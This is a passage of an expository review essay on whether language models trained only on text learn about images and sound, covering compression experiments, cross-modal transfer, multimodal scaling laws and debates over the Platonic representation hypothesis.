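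The model is unlikely to be using what it has read about the things pictured or recorded. An audio clip of an eighth of a second is too short for most spoken words, so knowing English vocabulary can hardly help. An image patch of 32 by 64 pixels may show only some fur or a piece of wall. Before the model could apply anything it had read about dogs, it would have to work out that the characters stand for brightness and that each row is 64 pixels long.

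Experiments could separate the two explanations more directly. An untrained network that learns from the file while compressing it is a more informative control than a network with random, fixed weights, which would lack both the knowledge and the skill at finding patterns. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues ran such a program, written by Fabrice Bellard, and it compressed their celebrity photographs to 28.1% of their original size, slightly better than their own best network. So a compressor can do very well on pictures without any prior knowledge of the world. However, Bellard's program had a gigabyte of photographs to learn from, while Chinchilla processed only 2,048 bytes at a time. Chinchilla must therefore have gained something useful from its training, whether facts or an ability to find patterns quickly.

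When Delétang and colleagues increased their small text-trained network from 800,000 parameters to 3.2 million, its compressed output for Wikipedia shrank from 21.7% to 17.0% of the original size, but its output for speech grew from 131% to 228%. This is evidence against the idea that a model that predicts text more accurately automatically knows more about everything else. It doesn't settle what happens in large models, which have learned more facts and are better at in-context learning.

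Better compression with more context is consistent with both in-context learning and prior knowledge of pictures. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla's compression of text, pictures and sound improved quickly as it saw more of each piece, as in-context learning predicts. But a model that already knew about pictures would also need to see part of one before it could recognise anything. Image GPT, for example, compressed one set of photographs to 17.5% with a context of 512 pixels and to 14.6% with 1,024.

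The most useful control would be a network as large as Chinchilla, trained on artificial sequences that are rich in patterns but contain no facts about the world, such as the output of randomly generated computer programs. If it compressed photographs as well as Chinchilla does, what Chinchilla had read about the world would be irrelevant to the result. None of these studies included such a control. For now, pattern-finding is the better explanation, because it explains the results without assuming that a model can recognise a dog in a string of unexplained characters.

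Delétang and colleagues also gave Chinchilla the left half of each row of a photograph and had it predict the right half, pixel by pixel. The results were incoherent, though less noisy than those from gzip. Chinchilla's continuations of speech tended to fall into loops. The image test was hard because the model continued each row without seeing the others, but nothing in the output suggested that it had recognised the scene.

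### What a pixel predictor has to know

A program can predict pixels well without recognising what they show. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, because most surfaces change colour gradually. Suppose that in some photographs, nine pixels in ten differ from the previous one by no more than four levels of brightness. A predictor could divide 90% of its probability equally among those nine levels and spread the rest over the other 247. Each ordinary pixel would take 3.3 bits and each exception 11.3, for an average of 4.1 bits instead of 8. This rule alone would compress the photographs to about 51% of their original size, close to Chinchilla's result on ImageNet, and it would work equally well on photographs of dogs or wallpaper.

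FLAC similarly estimates each audio measurement from the few before it and stores the errors, so it can compress a recorded lecture without identifying any words.

Recognising what is in a picture accounts for very few of the bits. ImageNet's usual set has 1,000 categories, so identifying one takes at most log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits. Information about the category could therefore save an ideal predictor no more than ten bits per picture on average, while the largest Chinchilla model needed about 7,900 bits for each small grey patch. Detailed information about dog anatomy could save an imperfect predictor more than ten bits, but most of the file would still encode texture and noise, which is also why pictures score so low on epiplexity. A model could improve its compression rate much more by handling film grain better than by learning to recognise every animal in the collection.

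This need not conflict with the close link that Huang and colleagues found between compression and benchmark scores, because that link depended on choosing texts to match each skill. *Ranking LLMs by compression* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found a positive correlation, in a smaller comparison of five models. The link in Huang and colleagues' study became much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of computer code. Even a slight mismatch weakened it. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from exams and textbooks, had a correlation of −0.89 with compression of web pages and −0.93 with compression of textbooks.

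So the number of bits a model needs to compress some material indicates its skill with similar material. If how well a model compresses web pages is a poor guide to its skill at mathematics, how well it predicts the brightness of neighbouring pixels is unlikely to be a good guide to whether it understands what a photograph shows.

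## Whether training on one kind of data helps with another

A compression test evaluates a text-trained model without training it further. Researchers can also continue training the model on another kind of data and check whether what it learned from text makes the new data easier to learn. They call this benefit transfer. If text and photographs are records of the same world, a network already trained on a lot of text should need fewer photographs than one with no earlier training.

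### Text-trained networks given pictures and sound

In 2021 Kevin Lu and colleagues published *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, an early test of whether training on text helps with other kinds of data. They froze the layers that hold almost all of GPT-2's parameters and trained only the input and output layers, plus a small number of parameters in between. The resulting model sorted the tiny photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories with 72.1% accuracy, about as well as a network of the same design with every parameter trained on the pictures. Lu and colleagues suggested that training on text had given GPT-2 a general ability to compute, which could be applied to other kinds of data.

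Later that year, Danielle Rothermel and colleagues found a fault in the comparison. Lu and colleagues had not properly tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves a network's parameters. When Rothermel and colleagues tuned it, the frozen networks lost their advantage. Text-trained networks still matched or beat networks that started with random parameters, but only if all their layers could change.

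In *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading*, Verma and Pilanci (2025) cut each picture into square patches and multiply each patch by a newly trained matrix, which gives it the same form as a word inside GPT-2. They keep GPT-2's original weights fixed and train a small correction that is added to some of them. For a matrix of 768 by 768 numbers, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, 768 by 8 and 8 by 768, so training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

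With this method, the smaller GPT-2 reached 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a larger one reached 78.4%, compared with 80.1% for a vision network that started from random weights. Accuracy on a collection of everyday sounds rose by almost four percentage points as the text model grew to about a billion parameters.

The results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. GPT-2 had to be trained on tens of thousands of labelled pictures, and it still did slightly worse than a network that had never been trained on text. The method involves training less than 2% as many parameters as the vision network does. But layers of random parameters can also pass on a good deal of information, which the new input and output parts can learn to use. Measuring how much the training on text contributed would require making the same small adjustments to a random network, and the CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't include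 that test.

### Which text helps a model to see

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, designed a better test, because they compared text with other text. They ran more than 100 experiments at Meta, using 500,000 hours of processor time. Each one went like this:

1. Train a language model from scratch on a chosen selection of text, with no pictures. The usual size was 3 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens.
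2. Attach a vision encoder, a separate network that has already learned from pictures and stays frozen. Train a small connector between the two on a million captioned images.
3. Train the combined system on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which come with pictures.
4. Test it on 16 sets of questions about pictures.

When only the text in the first step changes, any difference in the final scores must come from that change or from chance.

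Han and colleagues first trained 16 models, each on a single source. They grouped the test questions into four kinds. One kind, which they call vision-centric, involves counting objects, judging depth and solving visual puzzles. The models that did best on these questions were trained on code, mathematics, academic papers, or text full of visual description, such as writing about art and food.

The researchers then varied the proportions. Adding more text that involves reasoning kept improving the scores until it made up 75% of the total. A little text describing how things look was crucial, but adding more made almost no difference. They tested 30 mixtures to find the best balance and settled on about 60% reasoning and 15% description, which scored 32.7%. The exact proportions are not very reliable, because the worst of the 30 mixtures still scored 30.7% and each had only one training run.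 The broader trend is more believable because it appears across several series of models.

Han and colleagues conclude that training on text gives a model two separate advantages with pictures, which they call priors. Training on code, mathematics and science strengthens the reasoning prior. The perception prior comes from broad, varied text, and no specialised source improves it reliably. In a test of whether a given object appears in a picture, the model trained on general web pages did best, with its clearest lead on objects that fill less than 60% of the image. The researchers suspect this is because web pages mention far more small things than other kinds of writing do.

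The correlations across 105 models are weak evidence for two priors. The correlation was only 0.37 between scores on general perception and on reading text in images, and 0.33 between scores on the two reasoning-heavy groups of questions. A comparison of three vision encoders is more convincing. With every encoder, more reasoning text in the language model's training data led to better scores on the reasoning-heavy questions, and the curves were nearly the same. Scores on perception followed no common pattern. Two of the encoders were trained on images without captions, so the benefit does not depend on the encoder having been trained on language.

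Another experiment removed parts of the training in the third step. Removing the perception exercises lowered perception scores a lot, while removing the reasoning exercises did only modest harm. Han and colleagues infer that perception depends more on practice with pictures. However, the training included 1.8 million perception exercises and only 0.6 million reasoning exercises, so part of the difference may come from how many were removed.

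The researchers also asked models to explain their answers, and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the explanations became more than six times longer, but the share that made sense rose from 4.5% to only 9.5%.

### A larger test with a surprise in it

Finally, Han and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had worked best for language in the smaller experiments. The other used more code and mathematics and much less literature. They also tried "blind tuning", in which a model is first trained on the questions about pictures with the pictures removed. The table gives the average score, in percent, on each group of questions.

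| Model | General perception | Knowledge | Text and charts in images | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language mixture | 46.9 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 46.3 |
| More code and mathematics | 49.6 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 46.6 |
| The same, after blind tuning | 50.9 | 31.3 | 22.6 | 47.3 |

The model that had read more code and mathematics did better in every column. But it gained more than two points on each of the perception groups and well under one point on each of the reasoning-heavy ones (knowledge and vision-centric). This is the reverse of what would be expected from a reasoning prior. The same model was also better at language, overtaking the other after about 600 billion tokens. The simplest explanation is that it was a better model overall, and that a better language model makes better use of a vision encoder. That is still transfer from text to images, but it gives little support to the division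 into two priors.

Blind tuning raised the knowledge score by more than two points without showing the model any images. A model can partly guess the answers to many questions about pictures from their wording, so a high score doesn't prove that it used the picture. Han and colleagues also asked commercial models about images without attaching them. Several models answered anyway, and one described an urban street with trees.

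Text can also help train vision networks indirectly, because language models can write programs that draw scenes. Han and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who trained ordinary vision networks on such drawings and found that the networks could then handle real photographs. The model that produced the drawings was trained only on text, so text must contain at least some of the structure that a vision network needs.

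### Brackets before words

Transfer also works in the other direction, from data without words to language. In *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained small networks on piano music, computer code or strings of artificial brackets. They then froze each network except for its vocabulary, which they trained on Spanish. These networks predicted Spanish better than networks first trained on random sequences of words.

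Michael Hu and colleagues obtained a larger effect in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025). They trained a language model first on strings in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, and then on ordinary text. To predict such a string, a network has to keep track of which brackets are still open, much as a reader has to remember the subject of a long sentence until its verb arrives. Their billion-parameter model reached the same loss on ordinary text as one trained only on ordinary text, but with a third fewer tokens in total, so the bracket strings helped more than the same number of extra English tokens would have.

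*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reported that training a model on 164 million tokens from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to rules, improved its later language modelling by up to 6%. The rules were randomly generated. Finzi and colleagues had already found that some automata contain a lot of structure that a network can learn, while others contain almost none.

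Brackets contain no facts, so the networks must have gained a skill, such as keeping track of distant items, that is also needed for text. This suggests that structure matters more than modality, at least early in training. But it also weakens one argument for reading (c). A network trained on English may learn pictures faster without having learned from English what the world looks like, since brackets might have given it some of the same advantage. Han and colleagues' results with code are easy to interpret this way. The benefit is also only a head start, since brackets can't teach a model any words.

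### Scaling laws for more than one kind of data

In all these experiments, models trained on one kind of data and then another. Developers increasingly train a single model on all kinds of data from the start, and they predict its performance with scaling laws, like those behind the estimates of structure in text and pictures. A common form is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where the loss L is the unavoidable loss E plus one penalty for too few parameters (N) and another for too few training tokens (D).

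The exponents determine how best to divide a fixed amount of computation, C, between model size and data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a larger model has to train on less data. Making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller reduces the size penalty by about α% and increases the data penalty by about β%. At the best split the two changes cancel out, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and N^α and D^β have to grow in proportion. The best N therefore grows as C^a and the best D as C^b, with a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β).

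Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that scaling laws like those for text also fit networks that predict images, video and captioned pictures. Their results made it plausible that the same approach would work for every kind of data, but did not settle whether training one model on several kinds would make it better at each.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues compared a model trained on two kinds of data with separate models trained on one kind each. They call it synergy when the mixture lowers the loss, and competition when it raises the loss because both kinds need the same parameters. Their law predicts the mixed model's loss by averaging the two separate losses, subtracting a constant for synergy, and adding two penalties for competition, which shrink as the model and the dataset grow. A mixture may therefore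 raise the loss of a small model but lower that of a large one. They call the point where synergy and competition balance the competition barrier. The formula builds in some optimism, because a fixed benefit must eventually outweigh penalties that shrink towards zero.

### Captions hurt and silent video doesn't

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images together from scratch, so that none of a model's abilities could come from earlier training on text. LeCun is one of the paper's senior authors. The model predicts text one token at a time. For images, a frozen encoder turns each picture into 256 lists of numbers, and the model learns to recover these from a version mixed with random noise. The model has separate feed-forward layers for text and for images.

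The researchers trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text. They trained other models on the same amount of text plus an equal amount of video, captioned images or a mixture. They measured the effect on language using perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A perplexity of 13 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

Adding silent video without captions did not make the model worse at predicting web text, and may have made it slightly better. On a second collection of text, which differed more from the training data, every mixture did a little worse than text alone. Captioned images worsened prediction the most on both collections. Tong and colleagues think the captions caused this, because they are written unusually and shift the model away from ordinary prose. Captions that were less like the web text worsened prediction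 more, which supports this explanation.

The absence of harm is less impressive than it sounds, because the model with video did twice as much training for about the same language skill, and its separate layers kept the pictures from interfering with the text. Its perplexity barely changed, when it should have dropped noticeably if video had taught the model much that helps to predict sentences.

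The benefit in the other direction was larger. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the pictures the model generated, partly because the tests give the model a written description to follow. Tong and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about images. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

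They found a similar effect in robot navigation, where the model sees four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and predicts the next view. Replacing half the navigation data with ordinary video improved the results more than any other replacement. In another series of runs, the model performed competitively even when navigation data made up as little as 1% of its training. A model can evidently learn a good deal from ordinary video about how a scene changes as the viewer moves. Text also helped, though less than video.

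### Whether images need more data than text

Tong and colleagues also fitted scaling laws and found that images need more data than language does. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, reached a different answer from 268 training runs on text, images and audio. The table shows how much larger the best model and dataset become when a developer has 100 times as much computation. I calculated the figures from the published exponents.

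| Study and kind of data | Exponents (a, b) | Parameters grow by | Tokens grow by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, text | 0.47, 0.53 | 8.7 times | 11.5 times |
| Tong and colleagues, images | 0.37, 0.63 | 5.5 times | 18 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, text | 0.50, 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, images | 0.50, 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, audio | 0.62, 0.38 | 17 times | 6 times |

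If Tong and colleagues are right, a model with a trillion parameters would need 51 times as much image data for each token of text as a model with a billion. A developer would have to give the larger model too few images or far too much text.

The gap narrows in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Tong and colleagues found exponents of 0.41 and 0.59 for text in this design, and 0.36 and 0.64 for images. The model learned during training how to divide the sub-networks, and more of them came to handle text than images. The early layers had mostly text sub-networks, while later layers had more that handled images or both.

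Khandelwal and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models throughout, so the design alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The models differ more in how they encode images. Khandelwal and colleagues' model reads pictures as codes from a list of 131,000 and predicts the next code, as it does with words, while Tong and colleagues' model removes noise from lists of continuous numbers. As with the structure that Finzi and colleagues measured, the amount of data images need seems to depend on how they are encoded.

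### How much one kind of data interferes with another

The two studies disagree about interference as well. Khandelwal and colleagues replace the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective number. For text mixed with images, it is D × exp(v × h), where h is the share of images in the training data and v measures how much images help or harm. A second factor does the same for the model's size. They estimate v at −0.56 for the effect of images on text, so each kind of data makes the model a little worse at the other:

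- A developer has a trillion tokens of text and adds 100 billion tokens of images, which make up 9% of the total.
- The effective amount of text falls by a factor of exp(−0.56 × 0.09), or about 0.95.
- The images have therefore cancelled out about 50 billion tokens of text.

Images did even more harm to audio. Audio had no reliable effect on either of the others. The law predicted eight of the nine losses from three further runs to within 2.6%, so these effects are not just artifacts of the fit.

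Captions may explain much of the conflict. Khandelwal and colleagues' image data consists of captioned pictures, and in Tong and colleagues' experiments, captions harmed language while video without them did not. Neither study shows that pictures themselves harm language.

The overall effect of text on images (v = −0.58) also combines two opposite results. Khandelwal and colleagues found that v was +0.40 for predicting a caption from a picture and −0.72 for predicting a picture from its caption. Training on text therefore helps a model describe pictures but makes it worse at predicting the codes that make up a picture. This makes sense if text teaches which objects and events go together but nothing about the fine texture that fills most of an image file.

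### What only pairs can teach

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, point out that earlier scaling laws include the amount of text and the number of images a model is trained on, but not whether the text and images are paired, as a photograph is with its own caption. They kept the amount of each kind of data fixed and varied the share that came in pairs.

Their clearest experiment uses handwritten digits and recordings of spoken digits. The network sees four digits, hears four digits and has to produce four answers:

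- The first answer is in the picture only.
- The second is in the recording only.
- The third is in both.
- The fourth is the last digit of a sum, with one number in the picture and the other in the recording. If the picture shows 7 and the voice says 5, the answer is 2.

Knowing only one of the numbers doesn't help predict the fourth answer, because every result is still equally likely. Ma and Narayanan call this kind of information synergistic. Aghajanyan uses "synergy" differently, to mean any drop in loss from mixing data. Unpaired pictures and recordings helped with the first three answers, provided the network had seen some pairs, but never with the fourth.

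Even with paired data, the network stayed at chance on the fourth answer until it had seen roughly 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 in total, counting repeats. When all the pairs came at the start of training, the network learned to add but later forgot how. When they all came at the end, it learned much less than when they were spread throughout. Ma and Narayanan found a similar threshold, at around 2,500 pairs, in a test where a model has to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true.

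These were classification tasks, and the digit network had fewer than 500,000 parameters, so the thresholds will not carry over to large models. The principle should still apply, because it follows from how the task works. Adding a lot of silent video to a lot of text does not show a model which sights go with which words. The model could learn that only if the two collections had patterns similar enough to match without paired examples.

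By the same principle, a text-only model lacks synergistic information only when part of that information is never written down. If someone types "7" and "5", the text contains both numbers, so the model doesn't need a picture.

### Whether seeing improves reasoning

Many developers keep the language model frozen when they add vision, because training on images often makes it worse at text. In *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues found a way for images to help the language model instead. Their language model reads captions but never receives the matching photographs, which go to a frozen vision model. Training rewards the language model for treating two captions as similar when the vision model treats their photographs as similar. Ordinary training on text continues at the same time.

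The researchers tried this with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained from scratch. The best version scored 1.2 percentage points higher on average than the same model without the extra reward. They also applied it to seven larger models that had already finished their main training. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 41.6% to between 43.3% and 44.2%, depending on how they measured similarity. Llama 3.1 of the same size got slightly worse on the same problems. On tests of common sense, most scores changed by about a point or less.

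Arithmetic gained the most, which is odd because photographs contain little information about it. The reward may just discourage the model from overfitting, as many other constraints can. Repeating the procedure with the photographs shuffled among the captions would show whether the gains depend on what the photographs show. Until then, the title's claim is stronger than the evidence, though the result does count against the view that adding vision must harm a model's language ability.

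### One learning method for any data

Khandelwal and colleagues came closest to testing reading (b), that one learning method works on any encoded data. They used one network and one objective, predicting the next token, for text, images and audio, and the loss fell along predictable curves for all three. This is good support for a practical version of (b), although other people had first trained the encoders that turn images and sound into tokens.

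The encoder may matter less than that suggests. Tong and colleagues also gave their model raw pixels, cut into squares, without a trained encoder. This version generated worse images, but its answers to questions about images were only a little worse, and its text perplexity was the best of any version. A good encoding therefore reduces what the network has to learn, but a large enough network can apparently learn some of it without a trained encoder. However, they used different objectives for images and words, so their success is not evidence for a single method in the strict sense.

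A training method can work on every kind of data without training on one kind helping with another. The network that learned text, images and audio by one procedure also showed interference between them. Where transfer occurred, training on text generally helped with images more than the reverse. This gives some support to the view that general ability comes mainly from reading, but most of these studies measured language ability by how well a model predicts web pages, which seldom requires knowing such things as how far a full cup can tip before it spills. A model could therefore learn a great deal about cups from video with little change in its perplexity.

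## Whether text models and vision models form similar representations

Researchers can also check whether a network trained only on text and one trained only on pictures treat the same things as similar. If the kind of data does not matter, the two networks should largely agree on how similar dogs, cars and beaches are to one another.

### Comparing models that share no data

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. A vision model might use 768 numbers for a picture and a language model several thousand for a sentence. The numbers have no common meaning across models, so researchers can't compare the lists directly. But within each model, some items have similar lists and others have very different ones. Representational alignment is the degree to which the same items are similar or different in both models.

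To measure how similar the two models' representations are, researchers give pictures to the vision model and matching captions to the language model. For each picture-caption pair, they list the k nearest neighbours in each model and calculate what fraction of them appears in both lists. The average over all pairs is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose there are five photographs with captions such as "a red apple", and k is 2. The neighbours below are invented.

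| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the text model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | green apple, red car | green apple, lemon | 1 of 2 |
| Green apple | red apple, lemon | red apple, lemon | 2 of 2 |
| Lemon | green apple, yellow taxi | green apple, red apple | 1 of 2 |
| Red car | yellow taxi, red apple | yellow taxi, red apple | 2 of 2 |
| Yellow taxi | red car, lemon | red car, red apple | 1 of 2 |

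The models share seven neighbours out of ten, so the score is 0.7. If one model's two neighbours for each item were picked at random from the other four items, one of them would match the other model's list on average, so chance alone gives 0.5. The vision model weights colour more heavily, and the text model weights the kind of thing each item is. Some of their agreement is also forced, because there are only two vehicles and the second neighbour of each has to be a fruit.

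### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim that text and vision models form similar representations grew out of discussions at MIT in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Researchers were starting to see that larger models trained on more data got better at many tasks, but they didn't know why. Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student in Phillip Isola's laboratory, began meeting with Isola to discuss the question.

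*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, much as Sutskever called text a projection of the world.

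Huh and colleagues measured alignment on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, with k set to 10. Language models that predicted web text better tended to align more closely with vision models, and better vision models aligned more closely with language models. The researchers also found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

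The highest score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16. This is roughly 16 times what chance would give, but the two models still shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also set out an idealised argument:

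1. The world is a series of distinct events. A camera or a writer records each event, and different events always get different records.
2. A network learns to tell pairs of records that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random.
3. When it has learned this perfectly, the similarity between two records equals their pointwise mutual information, log₂ [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))], plus a constant.
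4. Each record stands for exactly one event, so these probabilities are the same for photographs and sentences. Both networks therefore arrive at the same similarities.

Suppose a dog appears in 10% of moments, barking occurs in 10%, and both occur in 5%. If they were unrelated, both would occur in only 1%. They occur together five times as often as that, so their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. This value would be the same whether it was calculated from a complete film or a complete diary of those moments.

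The argument depends on its first step, which assumes that every modality records the same events without losing anything. Suppose the diarist writes "dog" for both sheepdogs and poodles, and only the sheepdogs are usually near sheep. A network trained on film learns this difference, but a network trained on the diary learns only an average of how often dogs are near sheep, and can't separate the two kinds however long it trains on the same diary.

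Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may never fully convey a solar eclipse and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. They suggest that the amount of information text and images share limits how closely the models' representations can align, and they found that longer, more detailed captions increased alignment. They also found that networks arranged colours in roughly the same way whether they learned from colours that occur together in photographs or from colour words in text.

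*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It points out that the statistics are identical in every modality because the first step assumes lossless recording. This objection is hard to answer, since real captions leave out most of what a photograph records. The paper also objects that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This seems less serious, because networks could still converge on one way of representing that model.

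### Larger collections and newer models

Some people who favour learning from language alone took the hypothesis as support, reasoning that if every modality leads to the same representation, developers may as well use the most convenient one. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the evidence was much too weak for this. They mainly object that 1,024 pictures are too few. An item in a small collection may have the same neighbours in both models because nothing closer is available, as with the vehicles in the example above.

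They kept the same 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections:

| Collection searched | Score with 1 neighbour | Score with 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pictures from the web | 0.001 | 0.008 |

In larger collections, each model found closer matches, but vision and language models found different kinds. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed far higher between two vision models or two language models, with scores between about 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

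Alignment stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues lengthened the neighbour lists to 1% of each collection, or 150,000 neighbours in a collection of 15 million. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, also about 1%, so it measured only broad agreement, such as both models placing cars near other vehicles. Better language models still aligned more closely with vision models by this broad measure, but in a collection of a million pictures, the trend disappeared when the lists were limited to ten neighbours.

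The models could still have something in common despite a score near zero, because picking the same ten items out of 15 million is a very demanding test. A short web caption may also fit thousands of similar pictures, so the captions could explain much of the fall.

Koepke and colleagues checked this on ImageNet photographs, using captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini. Longer captions improved alignment only up to 100 to 250 words. They then compared the distances between all pairs of pictures with the distances between their captions. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. They conclude that both kinds of model represent fine detail but organise it differently.

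Their figures fit the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Within a single category of picture, where only fine detail can differ, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement among vision models. For the averages of whole categories, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So vision and language models seem to differ in overall layout at least as much as in detail. The captions also came from a model, and even 500 words leave out much of what a photograph shows.

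Another problem is that pictures and captions do not match one to one. When Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 captions for each picture, or 12 pictures for each caption, the scores fell. They attribute this mostly to a fault in the measure. If a collection contains 12 pictures made from one caption, each picture's nearest neighbours will probably be the other 11, while the caption's nearest neighbours are captions of different pictures, so the lists would differ even if both models understood the scene perfectly.

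They extended the original comparison to 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured ability by tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing the average. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common sense. With video instead of pictures, better language models aligned only slightly more closely, and with sound they aligned no more closely.

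### Scores that rise by chance

Large networks can also look more alike than they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. One is width, the number of values a network uses for each item. Some measures, including the common centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities at once and give unrelated representations a positive score that rises with width. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to match well by chance.

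Their correction uses the same data:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures.
2. Search all the pairs of layers for the highest score, exactly as in the real comparison.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Set any real score below the threshold to zero, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1.

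If the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85, because chance adds very little to that score. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

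This claim is weaker than the original. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the idealised argument implies that two models should have the same distances between items, while the nearest-neighbour score checks only which items are listed as neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) added the requirement that a shared neighbour be about equally similar to the item in both models. With a tolerance of 0.01, only about 5% of the original agreement remained. This is a strict test, since two models with identical neighbour lists would fail it if one spread all its items out a little more. Koepke and colleagues add that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a broad measure, so the "local" agreement that survives the correction is not agreement about fine detail.

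Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, go further and argue that no linear map can align current vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data, so they expect it to persist in larger models. Yet Huh and colleagues describe earlier work that produced good captions by connecting a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer. Both results can be right, because captioning may need only the broad agreement between representations that every study here found.

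### Cleaner captions

In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues defended part of the original claim in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). They suspected that poor captions had hidden the trend among newer models. They tested 21 language models on several sets of pictures and compared each model's alignment with its score on the knowledge benchmark MMLU:

| Captions | Correlation between alignment and MMLU score |
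|---|---|
| Short, written by a model | 0.26 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The same, shortened to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

With so few models, the first correlation could easily be due to chance. The last is more informative because it suggests that captions don't have to be long if they describe what matters in the picture. With the detailed captions, alignment also correlated with the ability to answer science questions (0.73), but not reliably with the ability to do school arithmetic.

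With good captions, text and vision models scored a little over 0.3 for similarity between their representations, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same modality. The text and vision models had never trained together, but their representations were more similar than those of the image and text encoders in CLIP, an OpenAI system trained specifically to match pictures with captions. A newer system of that type scored higher than both CLIP and the separately trained models.

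Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the shared structure, out of the 1,536 to 5,120 that the language models use. The rest may hold noise or information that only one modality provides. Their results are evidence against the claim that the trend has stopped for newer models. But because they too used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, they did not test whether agreement collapses in larger collections.

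### When two models must agree

LeCun doubts that text is enough, but he co-wrote the most ambitious attempt to prove the hypothesis, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026). A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs that should receive similar representations, and LeCun prefers this design to predicting pixels.

The theorem concerns a text encoder and an image encoder that train separately. It makes three assumptions:

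- Every possible state of the world has its own distinct record in each modality.
- The two encoders train on the same pairs of states. If the image encoder pairs two views of one kitchen, the text encoder pairs the corresponding descriptions.
- The best solution is unique except for rotation, which turns the whole arrangement without changing any distance or angle.

Under these conditions, the encoders learn the same representation up to a rotation. This is because each record stands for exactly one state, so replacing the records with their states makes the two training problems identical.

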